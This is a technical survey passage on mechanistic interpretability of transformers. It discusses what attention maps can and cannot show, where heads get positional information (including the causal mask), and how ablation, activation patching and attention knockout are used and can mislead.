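A token's vector soon contains information about more than the token itself, as B's does in the induction explanation. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports a stranger example, found with a tool Anthropic built for examining heads across large amounts of text. One head in Haiku attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh".

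The head's top tokens were mostly places, with some people and sports teams. It attended from "Knicks" to the basketball player Jason Kidd but not from "Nets", the team he is better known for. Luger and colleagues suspected that it attends between things that do not belong together. They wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to one country, though one of the five is foreign. The head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any of the others 98% of the time.

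The head's weights explain this pattern. After Luger and colleagues subtracted the averages, a country's query pointed away from the keys of its own cities, with a mean cosine similarity of −0.47, and was almost unrelated to the keys of foreign cities, at +0.01. The head's matrices reverse the relationship in the residual stream, where countries and their own cities were mildly similar, at +0.17.

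The attention from "Ivory" to "a" remained unexplained until Luger and colleagues applied query-key attribution. The largest term paired an Ivory Coast feature in the query with a Zambia feature in the key. The text was about a trip to Zambia, and Ivory Coast was the only other country it mentioned. The attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08 when they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", and to 0.10 when they replaced it with "Lusaka", the capital of Zambia.

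The word "a" carries no information about Zambia, so an earlier head must have added that information at its position. The only earlier token connected with Zambia was "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. Luger and colleagues looked for heads that attended from "a" to "chikumbuso" and found one that writes exactly the Zambia features the later head's key reads, an example of key composition. Someone looking only at the later head's attention map would see a strong weight on "a" and have no way to connect it with Zambia.

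The replacement experiment changed only the query side, so it shows that the attention depends on which country the head attends from. The evidence for the earlier head's role comes instead from what that head writes and where it attends. Blocking the route between the two heads, as path patching does, would test that role directly. The account of the query is also incomplete. When Luger and colleagues tried the other 51 African countries, the median attention to "a" was 0.27, well above Zambia's 0.08 but less than a third of Ivory Coast's 0.87, so being a country other than Zambia explains only part of the original weight. Luger and colleagues think they have found part of what the head does with places, and some of its strongest examples do not involve places.

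### One head on many texts

Haiku, like Pythia-160M, has heads whose labels poorly describe what they do on general text. Earlier work at Anthropic had identified a head that helps Haiku track the width of a line by attending from one line break to the previous one. Luger and colleagues found that on general text this head also attends from the second part of a split word to the first, as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability", and from the last three digits of a year to the 1 at the start. Its queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for the three behaviors.

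The examples suggested that the rule covered every year from 1000 to 1999, but when Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. Neither the attention maps nor query-key attribution had shown this limit.

Luger and colleagues also went back to a head from the multiple-choice study. None of the texts on which it was most active contained a multiple-choice question. In sentiment-labeling tasks and dialogues, for example, it attended to relevant content and copied it. The features involved differed between kinds of text, but the head's key matrix mapped many of them to similar directions. Their best guess is that the head has one general function, finding whatever the model has marked as relevant. They are not fully convinced, because they have no description of that function precise enough to test on new examples.

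### The dispute over attention as explanation

The argument over what attention weights explain began with older models. In 2019, many text classifiers used a recurrent network, which reads words in sequence, followed by a single attention layer that combined the network's output vectors. Researchers often presented the attention weights as showing which words had led to a prediction.

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) proposed two tests of whether attention weights explain a prediction. The weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and substituting very different weights should change the prediction.

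Attention weights often failed the first test, agreement with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each word. Jain and Wallace compared how the two measures ranked the words, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning none. For a recurrent network that sorted posts into hockey and baseball, agreement was 0.07 for one class and 0.21 for the other. When they replaced it with a network that processed each word separately, agreement rose to 0.79 and 0.75. The same pattern appeared on the other datasets, probably because a recurrent network mixes information from many words into each vector, so the weight on a vector is no longer the weight on a word.

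The second test kept the vectors fixed and changed only the attention weights. In one negative film review, the model attended strongly to "waste". Jain and Wallace found weights that favored "was" instead and gave essentially the same prediction. They could often find weights almost as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by at most 0.01. Diabetes diagnosis was an exception. When the records indicated diabetes, changing the weights did change the prediction, perhaps because a few words were decisive.

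Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the results on agreement but objected to the second test. A model computes its attention weights with parameters trained together with the rest of the model, so no trained model has been shown to produce weights that were chosen separately for each text. They also argued that attention can provide *an* explanation, even if it isn't the only one.

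Their experiments narrowed the disagreement. Forcing the weights to be equal hardly hurt the classifiers on two news datasets, so those datasets were of little use for testing learned attention. Next, they trained whole models to match the original predictions with different weights. This worked, but the weights could not differ as much from the originals as when Jain and Wallace chose them for each text separately. Finally, they gave each set of weights to a simple model that reads words without context. On the diabetes task, the original weights gave it an F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, of 0.753. The alternative weights gave 0.503 and equal weights 0.404, so the original weights had captured something about which words matter. The alternatives were also much worse on two of the other three datasets, but they matched the originals on anemia diagnosis.

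Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that alternative weights exist for some tasks and that this should worry anyone seeking "one true, faithful interpretation". They distinguished a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a reader, from a faithful one, which describes how the model reached its prediction. A circuit explanation has to be faithful. Finding other weights that give the same answer does not show that the model didn't use the original ones. The weak agreement between attention weights and word importance is a more serious objection. It probably also matters more for transformers, because many layers mix information between positions before a late head reads it. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe the dispute as one reason researchers moved from looking at attention to intervening on heads.

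### Reading an algorithm from the maps

Bracket matching is a cleaner test because its usual algorithm is well known. A program keeps a stack of open brackets and removes the most recent one when it reaches the matching closing bracket. Earlier researchers had seen transformers attend to the most recent unmatched bracket, as if reading the top of a stack.

Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) proved in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* that a two-layer transformer can match brackets of several types even if its second layer attends equally to everything. For example, in the text "[()", the first layer records each bracket's type and depth. In the second layer, the values for "(" and ")" can be equal and opposite, so they cancel, leaving only the value for "[". Later computation can read this and predict "]". If several brackets remain open, their depths identify the innermost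 one. The information about matching is all in the values, so the second layer's uniform attention map doesn't show it.

Training did not favor attention maps that look like a stack either. Wen and colleagues trained small two-layer models that predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy, but most of the models' maps did not resemble a stack. On one string of brackets, the average difference between maps from 40 random starting points was 2.20 for models with position information and 2.27 for models without it, close to the 2.85 between purely random maps.

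These models were trained on strings shorter than 28 brackets, and their accuracy was well below perfect on strings of 400 to 500, so some of the odd maps may reflect the models' imperfect parsing methods. Wen and colleagues also say that their results do not rule out readable maps or contradict detailed studies of particular circuits. But the uniform-attention proof applies to strings of any length, so a correct algorithm need not be visible in an attention map.

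*Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow*, a 2026 blog post, describes a small model that receives a row of memory cells and an address, and outputs the bit stored at that address. The model's behavior was clear, since flipping the addressed bit changed the output about 99.5% of the time, while flipping any other bit changed it about 0.5% of the time. The attention maps were clear only with a small memory, where they showed one layer gathering the address and the next attending to the right cell. With a larger memory, the final query barely favored the right cell for most addresses.

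The post recovers the route by exchanging residual stream vectors between runs with different bits, one layer and position at a time. This showed the bit moving from its cell towards the output position across several layers. The data refuted the author's two earlier guesses, first that one layer refines a lookup begun by earlier layers, and then that different heads handle different addresses.

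## Arguing by elimination, and the sources of information it overlooks

An attention map doesn't show what information a head received, so researchers often infer it by elimination. The argument has four steps:

1. A component needs fact *F* to do what it does.
2. *F* could reach the component only through channels 1 to *n*.
3. *F* did not come through channels 1 to *n* − 1.
4. So *F* came through channel *n*.

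A channel is any way for information to enter a component, such as a head's query or the output of a particular earlier component. Wang and colleagues argued by elimination about the Name Mover Heads when they set aside the values and keys and examined the queries.

The logic is valid, so mistakes come from the premises. The list in step 2 may leave out a channel, and experiments on the listed channels may never reveal it. Olsson and colleagues suggest that induction heads are the main reason a two-layer attention-only model predicts better as a text goes on, partly because "there doesn't seem to really be an alternative mechanism". They rate this evidence as weak, which seems right because it depends on nobody having overlooked another mechanism.

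Step 3 usually rests on blocking a channel, which means replacing what it carries with something uninformative, and finding that the component still works. The result depends on how the channels share the information:

| How channels 1 and 2 carry *F* | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only channel 1 carries it | fails | works | fails |
| Each carries all of it | works | works | fails |
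| Each carries a part, and the component needs both | fails | fails | fails |

If two channels each carry all of *F*, blocking them one at a time makes both look irrelevant. A researcher who had listed a third channel would then wrongly conclude that *F* came through it. A block can also be incomplete and let enough of *F* through for the component to work as before.

The same reasoning has a negative form, which concludes that a component has no access to *F* after ruling out all *n* channels. This form is riskier because its conclusion is wrong if any channel missing from the list carries *F*, while a positive argument may still pick the right channel from an incomplete list.

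### Where previous-token heads get their positions

Positional information is a good test of these arguments because the list of sources looks short. A previous-token head has to favor the position just before the current one. The obvious source of that information is the positional embeddings, the vectors for each position that models like GPT-2 small add to the token vectors at the start.

The obvious answer is correct for a head in the first layer. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* examines one in a two-layer attention-only model by running the model with only its positional embeddings, then with only its token embeddings. The head's scores from position 8 peaked at position 7 in the first run, while its scores in the second, averaged over random text, were flat except at the start token. Only the two kinds of embedding can affect these scores, because no other component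 has written to the residual stream by this point.

GPT-2 small's clearest previous-token heads are in later layers. The sharpest is head 4.11 (head 11 in layer 4, counting both from zero), also written L4H11. On average, it attends to the previous token about a hundred times as much as to a token at any other distance.

To test where previous-token heads get positional information, researchers averaged GPT-2 small's positional embeddings in groups of ten, so that ten neighboring positions shared one vector. The attention maps of heads 2.2, 3.3 and 4.11 hardly changed, although a head relying only on positional embeddings could no longer have picked out the previous token within a group. The model could also still repeat a phrase in the right order, giving more than 99% probability to "apple" as the first word of "apple orange" and to "orange" as the first word of "orange apple". Performance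 broke down only when groups reached about 50 to 100 positions.

The overlooked source was the causal mask. In a second experiment, the researchers left the positional embeddings intact but stopped every fifth position from attending to the position before it in layers 0 to 3. This disrupted head 4.11, so accurate positional embeddings were not enough. The head depended on information that earlier heads had moved from the previous position.

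This block removes more than positional information, because the earlier heads also carry the identity of the previous token. The better evidence for the mask's role is how those earlier heads compute their scores. In heads 2.2 and 3.3, nearby positions get higher scores the later they are, except for a dip at the current token. With invented numbers, a head at position 9 might do this:

| Position | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 (current) | 10 | 11 |
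|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Attention weight | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.03 | masked | masked |

These heads give their highest scores to tokens after the current one, but the mask removes those tokens. The heads also give low scores to tokens that match the current one. This causes the dip at the current token and leaves the previous token with the highest remaining score. It also makes the heads do badly when the same word occurs twice in a row.

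These heads still need keys that distinguish later positions from earlier ones. To find what information the keys use, the researchers gave GPT-2 small one word repeated 1,024 times and subtracted the average vector, leaving mostly positional information. By layer 2, the positional vectors differed considerably from the original embeddings. Averaging these vectors in groups of ten just before layer 2 badly damaged head 2.2's attention map. Doing the same just before layer 4 barely affected head 4.11, which mostly reads what earlier previous-token heads have written.

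The first experiment had therefore only partly blocked positional information. Each group of ten still had its own vector, and the first layers restored the finer detail before head 2.2 read it. GPT-2 small may well use its positional embeddings for approximate positions and the mask for exact order.

The model also seems to have backup channels. Redirecting head 4.11's attention had little effect on which word the model repeated until the researchers doubled the head's output, possibly because later heads also read the output of the earlier previous-token heads directly.

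### How a position can come from the mask

Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved that one layer can recover a token's absolute position without any positional embeddings. Their construction uses a single head with identical keys everywhere, a value of 1 at the start token and a value of 0 at every other token. Because of the mask, the head at position *t* has *t* positions to attend to, and it gives each the same weight:

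$$a_{tj} = \frac{1}{t}, \qquad \sum_{j \leq t} a_{tj} v_j = \frac{1}{t}.$$

The head writes 0.25 at the fourth position and 0.1 at the tenth. The MLP layer can then convert 1/*t* into the position *t*. Kazemnejad and colleagues also proved that once absolute positions are in the residual stream, later heads can have attention scores that depend on the distance between two tokens.

No query, key or value in that first head contains a position. The positional information comes from the number of terms in the softmax denominator. A researcher who assumed that queries, keys and values were the only channels and carefully checked each one would wrongly conclude that the head cannot produce positional information.

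The mask can't provide information about position when every token is identical. Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, proved that in this case a model without positional embeddings gives the same output at every position, because averaging identical values gives the same result however many there are. The start token avoids this problem because its value differs from the others. Precision is another limit, because 1/*t* changes by about 0.009 between positions 10 and 11 but by only about 0.000001 between positions 1,000 and 1,001.

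Something close to this construction appears in a trained model that also has positional embeddings. The model has four layers of attention heads and no MLP layers, and researchers studied how it completes Python docstrings. These docstrings describe each of a function's arguments on its own line, which starts with "param" followed by the argument's name. At the third "param", head 1.4 acts as an induction head and attends to the names that followed the first two. It attends much more to the second name than to the first, although a simple induction mechanism would treat them equally.

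The researchers tested the natural guess that head 1.4 uses positional embeddings to favor recent tokens. Swapping the positional embeddings of the two names in what the head reads barely changed its attention. Swapping the embeddings across the whole line also had little effect, as did allowing for positional information that layer 0 had already copied.

They then looked at head 0.4, which gives roughly the same score to every position. Its weight on the start token therefore falls as more tokens become available, much as in Kazemnejad and colleagues' proof. When the researchers swapped head 0.4's attention weights at the two names, head 1.4 switched to attending more to the first name. This is more specific evidence than the disruption of head 4.11 in GPT-2 small. Many kinds of damage can disrupt a head, but a reversal suggests the swap exchanged the information the head was using.

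### Models with no positional embeddings

Some language models are trained without positional embeddings. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained one with 1.3 billion parameters. Its perplexity (the exponential of its average loss, so lower is better) was 13.10, compared with 13.05 for an otherwise similar model with learned positional embeddings.

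Probes found no positional information at the start of the network but recovered it within four layers. By the middle layers, the probes predicted absolute positions about as well as in the standard model, although they were less accurate later in the text, as expected if the signal resembles 1/*t*. The model also used the order of its tokens. Shuffling the text before a chosen token raised the loss on that token from about 4 to about 11, but would not have changed the loss of a model that ignored order.

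Haviv and colleagues also tested what happens without either source. They trained models to fill in blanks, a task that uses no causal mask. Perplexity was about 4 with positional embeddings and 147 without them. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) explains the difference by showing that attention with neither a mask nor positional encodings cannot take token order into account.

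The causal mask provides positional information even in an untrained network. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models Without Positional Embeddings* (2023) reports that a probe could recover positions from a network with random, frozen weights and random input vectors, and that the probe did better with more layers.

A model that could get token positions from the mask may still rely on another source. Many current models use rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by angles proportional to its position. Gelberg and colleagues removed this encoding from several trained models and then had to train them a little more. A model with 360 million parameters regained over 95% of its performance after less than 1% of its original training. The mask could evidently supply the positions instead, but the need for more training suggests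 that the original weights relied on the rotations.

Rotary encoding makes a score depend on the distance between two tokens and not on their absolute positions. This has led to the claim that a model should be unable to distinguish position 50 from position 100 except through its relations to other tokens. But Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, found traces of absolute position in the attention of Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. They measured how much absolute positions improved predictions of attention after accounting for distance. When they removed the mask, this improvement fell to between 9% and 35% of its original value.

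Ruscio and colleagues attribute the effect that remains after removing the mask to positional information in the residual stream. This is itself an argument by elimination, and it relies on the assumption that removing the mask otherwise changes the network's internal values little, which they acknowledge is only approximately true. In Llama-3.2-3B, they traced part of the remaining effect to the start token, because replacing that token's embedding removed 40% of the effect at the first five positions. They did not isolate the sources of the other 60%.

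Their narrower blocks show how little a block can remove. In a smaller Llama model, they deleted the one direction in the residual stream that best predicted position, and the measure fell by only 3%. Disabling the 52 heads that attend most to the start token lowered it by 8%, but disabling 52 random heads lowered it by 17%. The information may be spread over many directions in the residual stream, so the small effects don't mean that the stream is irrelevant.

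Newer designs add a source of information that is easy to miss. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (Dawes, Alonso and colleagues, 2026) studies models that alternate two kinds of attention layer. One kind attends only to a window of recent tokens, and the other attends to the whole text but has no positional encoding. Kimi K3 has a similar design, with a form of linear attention in its local layers.

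Suppose each local head simply averages the last *w* values, and the values are unrelated to one another. Two positions that are *d* apart then share *w* − *d* of the values they average, so the cosine similarity of the head's outputs is about

$$1 - \frac{d}{w} \quad \text{for } d < w,$$

and zero beyond that. With a window of 64, neighboring outputs have a similarity of about 0.98, and outputs 32 apart have a similarity of 0.5. A later head can use this similarity to favor recent tokens. A head that averages the whole text so far provides a much weaker signal, because its outputs at positions 990 and 1,000 share 99% of their terms. Dawes and colleagues found the predicted pattern in untrained models, and it grew stronger with training.

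Such mixed models encode the distance between tokens rather than their absolute positions, so earlier researchers' failure to recover absolute positions with probes did not show that the models lack positional information. Designers now use implicit positions. For example, *NVIDIA Nemotron Parse 1.1* (2025) describes a document-reading model whose text decoder has no positional embeddings and relies on the mask.

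### Two claims of impossibility

Claims that a head cannot do something without positional encoding are often true of a single head but false of a whole network. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) proves that a head without positional encoding cannot learn to attend reliably to the previous token. The counterexample is a start token followed by the same word twice. The two copies have identical keys, so the head must give them equal weight, and neither can receive more than half.

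The keys are identical only if no earlier layer has made them different. After one layer of the 1/*t* construction, the first copy's vector contains 1/2 and the second's contains 1/3. Barbero and colleagues say their result covers only a head operating in isolation, not several heads in sequence. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) gives a construction that needs three layers and no positional encoding. The first layer recovers positions, the second contains a previous-token head, and the third completes the induction.

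The other claim concerns induction by query composition, in which an earlier head copies the position of the first A to the second A. Olsson and colleagues report evidence of this in GPT-2, but say that their own models, which don't add positions to the residual stream, can't use it.

*Induction heads—illustrated* likewise calls this form of induction impossible for models whose positional embeddings enter only the queries and keys, because a head copies what its values contain. But a head can also get positional information from the causal mask. A first-layer head could use the mask to write 1/*t* at the first A, a second-layer head could copy that number to the second A, and a third-layer head could use it in its query to find B. The walkthrough allows for this in its caveat that models may rederive positions, though its author knew of no evidence that any model performs induction this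 way.

That route takes three layers, so the claim might still seem safe for two-layer models. But attention weights can carry a position even when the values do not. Suppose that only the start token has a nonzero value, and that a first-layer head at the second A gives the start token a score of 5. The key at the first A contains its position, so its score can vary with that position:

| Position of the first A | Score of the first A | Weight on the start token |
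|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 6 | 0.27 |

This assumes that all other positions, including the second A, receive negligible weight. The head's output is a fixed vector multiplied by the weight in the last column, so it encodes where the first A was. A second-layer head could in principle use that information in its query to attend to the position after the first A. Training may never produce this mechanism, but because it is possible, "impossible" is too strong even for two layers. Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular model uses it.

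### How to carry out a sound elimination

These cases suggest a procedure:

1. State exactly what *F* is and on which inputs the component needs it. Absolute position, approximate position and distance between tokens are different facts, and ruling out one does not rule out the others.
2. List the channels from the computational graph, the full record of what each operation reads, and not from what the designers meant each part to do. Head 4.11 reads a sum of 54 terms at each position: two embeddings and the outputs of 48 heads and four MLP layers. Any of them can affect its queries, keys or values. The list must also include the number of positions that the head can attend to and their scores, since the softmax depends on both.
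3. Check that each block removes *F*. One way is to confirm that it stops a component that is known to depend on the channel. Averaging positions just before layer 2 passed this check because it damaged head 2.2, so its small effect just before layer 4 is informative about head 4.11.
4. Block the channels singly and then jointly. Testing every combination of 54 terms would take about 18 quadrillion runs, so in practice researchers have to group them, for example by layer. The most useful joint test blocks everything except the channel that supposedly carries *F*.
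5. Confirm that the remaining channel suffices. The component should still work when *F* can reach it only through that channel, and changing *F* there should change what the component does in the predicted direction. The docstring researchers made the second check when they swapped head 0.4's attention weights, but not the first. If the component fails with only one channel open, either it needs information from another channel or the blocks have damaged something besides *F*.

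## Ablation and activation patching: whether available information is used

The damage caused by blocking a value depends on what replaces it. In an ablation test, researchers run the network on an input, replace one component's output with a value that carries no information about that input, run the later layers as usual, and measure the change in the logit difference or the loss. This tests whether the behaviour depends on anything the component wrote. In activation patching, the replacement value comes from a run on a second input, so the test shows only whether the behaviour depends on what differs between the two inputs at that point.

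### What to put in a component's place

There are four common ablations. Zero ablation writes a vector of zeros. Mean ablation writes the component's average output over a set of inputs. Resampling writes its output on another input drawn at random from the set. Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson proposed, writes the constant vector that disturbs the network's predictions least:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x \, L\big(M(x; a),\, M(x)\big)$$

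Here *M(x)* is the normal prediction on input *x*, *M(x; a)* is the prediction when the component's output is set to *a*, and *L* measures how far apart the two predictions are.

Suppose a head writes 9 in some direction of the residual stream when the first name in a sentence repeats and 11 when the second name does, and the two cases are equally common. The information about which name repeats is in the difference of 2. The average of 10 is the same on every input, and later components have adapted to it during training.

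| Ablation | Value written | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Removes the constant 10 as well as the fact |
| Mean | 10 | The head never writes this value on its own |
| Resampling | 9 or 11 at random | Familiar value, but wrong half the time |
| Optimal | The least harmful constant | May also be a value the head never writes |

All four remove the fact, but zero ablation may disrupt the network for an unrelated reason. Mean ablation is gentler here, though an average can also be far from any activation the network normally produces. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) gives the example of two neurons whose joint activity always lies on a circle. Their mean is the centre, which no input produces. A mean also keeps whatever the inputs have in common. The average over a set of Python docstrings still encodes that the text is Python, so a component that only recognizes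 Python would look unimportant.

Li and Janson distinguish two ways that replacing a value can do harm. "Deletion" is the loss of information that later components needed. "Spoofing" is harm caused by the new value itself. The new value may lead later components to process the input as if it were a different one, or it may be inconsistent with other components' outputs and produce combinations that never occurred in training. Resampling is prone to spoofing because the new value carries specific information about the wrong input.

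Optimal ablation minimizes spoofing. No replacement chosen without looking at the input can do less damage than $a^*$, because a random replacement's expected loss is an average of the losses from constants, and an average can't be lower than its smallest value. On Wang and colleagues' task with the two names, the median component's loss under optimal ablation was 33% of its loss under mean ablation, 18% of its loss under resampling and 11% of its loss under zero ablation. Most of the damage that the usual methods measure therefore came from the replacement, not from the missing information.

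Like the mean, the fitted constant tests only for information that varies within the set of inputs. If the correct answer were "Mary" on every input, the constant could supply "Mary", and the component would look dispensable.

### Patching between two inputs

*PatchLens* (2026) describes activation patching with two prompts and three runs:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it continues with "Paris", and save its internal values.
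2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", which it continues with "Rome".
3. Run the second prompt again, but overwrite the value at one layer and position with the saved one.

If the prediction moves towards "Paris", the saved value carried information that distinguishes the landmarks, and later layers used it. If nothing changes, the value may still carry relevant information that affects the prediction only in combination with another value, so *PatchLens* concludes too quickly that the information was elsewhere.

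The second prompt determines what the test can find. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching from "Il Colosseo è dentro" would show where the model represents the language, and patching from "The Louvre is in" would show where it represents the landmark. Neither would find a component that detects that the sentence is about a location, because the original prompt and both alternatives are about locations.

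Early work on factual recall added random noise to the word embeddings instead of using a second prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with slightly less noise than that work used, the model can still recover the right answer. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, studied this kind of recovery in a ten-layer model trained on number sequences. They corrupted some of the numbers and then restored the original internal values at one position at a time. In the first layer, restoring a corrupted position had about 20 times the effect of restoring an intact one. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring intact positions had the larger effect, and by the last layers nearly all of the effect came from restoring the position where the model makes its prediction. So even when a word is corrupted, the model may be able to work out the missing fact from the rest of the text.

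The metric used to score a patch can also mislead. Suppose that swapping two names changes the logit difference from 3 to −3. A patch that destroyed all information about both names would bring the difference to 0, so the patched component would seem to account for half the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking each name's logit separately.

### AND circuits and OR circuits

Researchers can patch in either direction. They can put a value from the counterfactual input into the run on the reference input and see whether the behaviour breaks, which tests whether the original value was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising. In denoising, researchers put a value from the reference input into the counterfactual run and see whether the behaviour returns, which tests whether that value is sufficient.

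Ablation and activation patching can lead to opposite conclusions about the same component. Suppose components A and B each output 1 on the reference input and 0 on the counterfactual input, and a third component, C, combines their outputs to produce the behaviour.

| Run | A | B | C = A AND B | C = A OR B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Counterfactual | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reference with A noised | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
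| Counterfactual with A denoised | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the AND circuit, noising A breaks the behaviour, but denoising A does nothing because B is still 0. In the OR circuit, noising A does nothing because B alone is enough, but denoising A restores the behaviour. The same goes for B, so denoising misses both components in the AND circuit and noising misses both in the OR circuit. Noising and denoising each find C in both circuits.

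Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the AND case with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there raises the logit for "Prize" if both words are present. If the counterfactual input is two random words, noising shows that both the head and the neuron are necessary. Denoising identifies only the neuron, whose saved value already reflects both words. Restoring a late component can therefore bring back the whole behaviour even if earlier components are needed to produce it.

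The result depends on the counterfactual input. If we replace only "Nobel" with a random word, denoising the head does restore "Prize", because "Peace" is still in the text.

### Following one name through the docstring circuit

In the docstring task, a function's definition lists the arguments A, B and C in that order, among others. The docstring describes A, then B, and after the third "param" the model has to predict C. It can do so by finding which argument follows B in the definition.

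To trace how the model uses B, the researchers replaced A and B in the definition with random words and left the docstring alone. They then noised the reference run with the residual stream vectors from this second input, one layer and position at a time. The position where this did the most damage moved as the layers went by (counting from zero):

| Vectors replaced | Most important position | What moves the information on |
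|---|---|---|
| Before layer 1 | B | Head 1.4 writes at the comma after B |
| Before layer 2 | The comma after B | Head 2.0 writes at C |
| Before layer 3 | C | Heads 3.0 and 3.6 write at the third "param" |
| After layer 3 | The third "param" | Conversion to logits |

The heads were identified by patching each head's output separately and then checking where the important ones attend. The handover was only partial before layer 2, because B's own position still had some effect at that stage.

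By layer 3, replacing the vector at B's position made no important difference to the answer. That vector almost certainly still contained B's name, because the token's embedding stays in the residual stream unless something cancels it. A probe would probably find the name there, and the heads in layer 3 could have attended to it, but the model had stopped relying on it at that position.

In the last move, unlike the others, information about B affects where heads attend. Head 1.4 has already brought B's name from the docstring to the third "param". Heads 3.0 and 3.6 appear to match this name with the information about B that has arrived at C, so they attend about twice as much to C as to the other arguments, and they copy C's name. The final vector therefore depends on B in the definition, but it need not contain anything these heads copied from B.

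These patches also missed two heads that the researchers consider essential. Head 0.4 gives head 1.4 positional information, which does not depend on the argument names and so was the same in both runs. Head 0.2, a previous-token head, copies "param" to the argument after it, and patching revealed its role only when the researchers changed "param" itself.

As a final check, the researchers kept eight heads and patched all the others with values from altered prompts. The eight heads chose the right argument 42% of the time, compared with 56% for the full model and 17% for chance. They recovered 25 of the 39 percentage points by which the full model beats chance, so the circuit accounts for much of the behaviour but misses a substantial part. Adding three more heads raised accuracy to 58%, slightly above the full model.

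Removing two heads from the full model raised its accuracy to 72%, so those heads had been lowering it. The 58% is therefore hard to interpret, because a circuit can match the full model by leaving out helpful and harmful heads whose effects cancel. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this as an unsolved problem.

### Blocking attention between positions

Patching shows where a value matters. To study when information moves from one position to another, *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) introduced attention knockout. This method sets the attention scores between two chosen positions to minus infinity before the softmax, in every head of a layer. The corresponding attention weights become zero, so no information can pass directly between those positions in that layer.

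Geva and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts for each. A typical prompt is "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should continue with "Apple". When they stopped the last position from attending to the subject, "Beats Music", in the middle-to-upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45% when the block was in earlier layers. The last position thus seems to collect the relation first and the subject afterwards.

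Blocking a connection in a single layer can fail because the information has already crossed in an earlier one. Geva and colleagues therefore blocked the connection in nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Even then, information about the subject could reach the last position through the words in between. Knockout also raises the head's weights on the remaining positions. If a head's weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, blocking the first leaves 0.75 and 0.25, so the head copies more than usual from the other two positions.

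In the same study, setting MLP outputs to zero at the subject's last token removed most of the subject-related words that could be decoded there, while zeroing attention outputs removed far fewer. However, *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more than MLP layers at that position.

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, combined knockout with a form of mean ablation to find out how little communication mental arithmetic needs. They had Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, answer problems such as "42 + 20 − 15 =" in one token. The model could in principle add the first two numbers at the second number's position, then pass the sum to later positions.

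To test whether the model needs any such early step, Mamidanna and colleagues let the first 15 layers run, then replaced each position's vector with an average. They averaged over problems of the same form with the same token at that position but random numbers elsewhere. The vector at "20" could therefore encode that number and the kind of problem, but nothing about the 42. In the next two layers, only the last position could attend to the others. After that, every position could attend only to itself and the start token.

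This stripped-down model correctly answered 99.5% of the A + B + C problems that the full model gets right. Early communication between the numbers is therefore unnecessary, and two layers are enough to bring them together at the end. In the otherwise intact model, blocking the last position's attention in the first of these layers hurt accuracy on every type of problem, and blocking it in the second hurt accuracy on all but two types, which supports the importance of both layers.

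The result depended on the type of ablation. Mamidanna and colleagues tried four other ways of keeping numbers apart in the early layers, including using averages over random tokens and letting each position attend only to itself and the start token. The stripped-down model got nothing right with any of them, because the replacements had removed general information about the task or given the later layers vectors they couldn't handle. Anyone who had tried only these four methods would have wrongly concluded that the numbers must interact early.

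The intact model may not do all the work at the last position. Blocking that position's attention in layer 13 damaged the intact model's answers to A − B − C, yet the stripped-down model allowed no such communication in layer 13 and still solved 99.5% of those problems. The intact model apparently uses a transfer of information that isn't necessary for solving them. The result is also narrow, because the stripped-down model failed almost completely when the same sums were written as word problems or Python code, which the intact model answered nearly perfectly.

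### Self-repair

The biggest problem for ablation is that later components can make up for the damage. Wang and colleagues discovered this when they ablated Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small and other heads, which they called "Backup Name Mover Heads", began to copy the correct name. In the terms above, a main head and its backup form an OR circuit, so noising the main head makes it look less important than it is.

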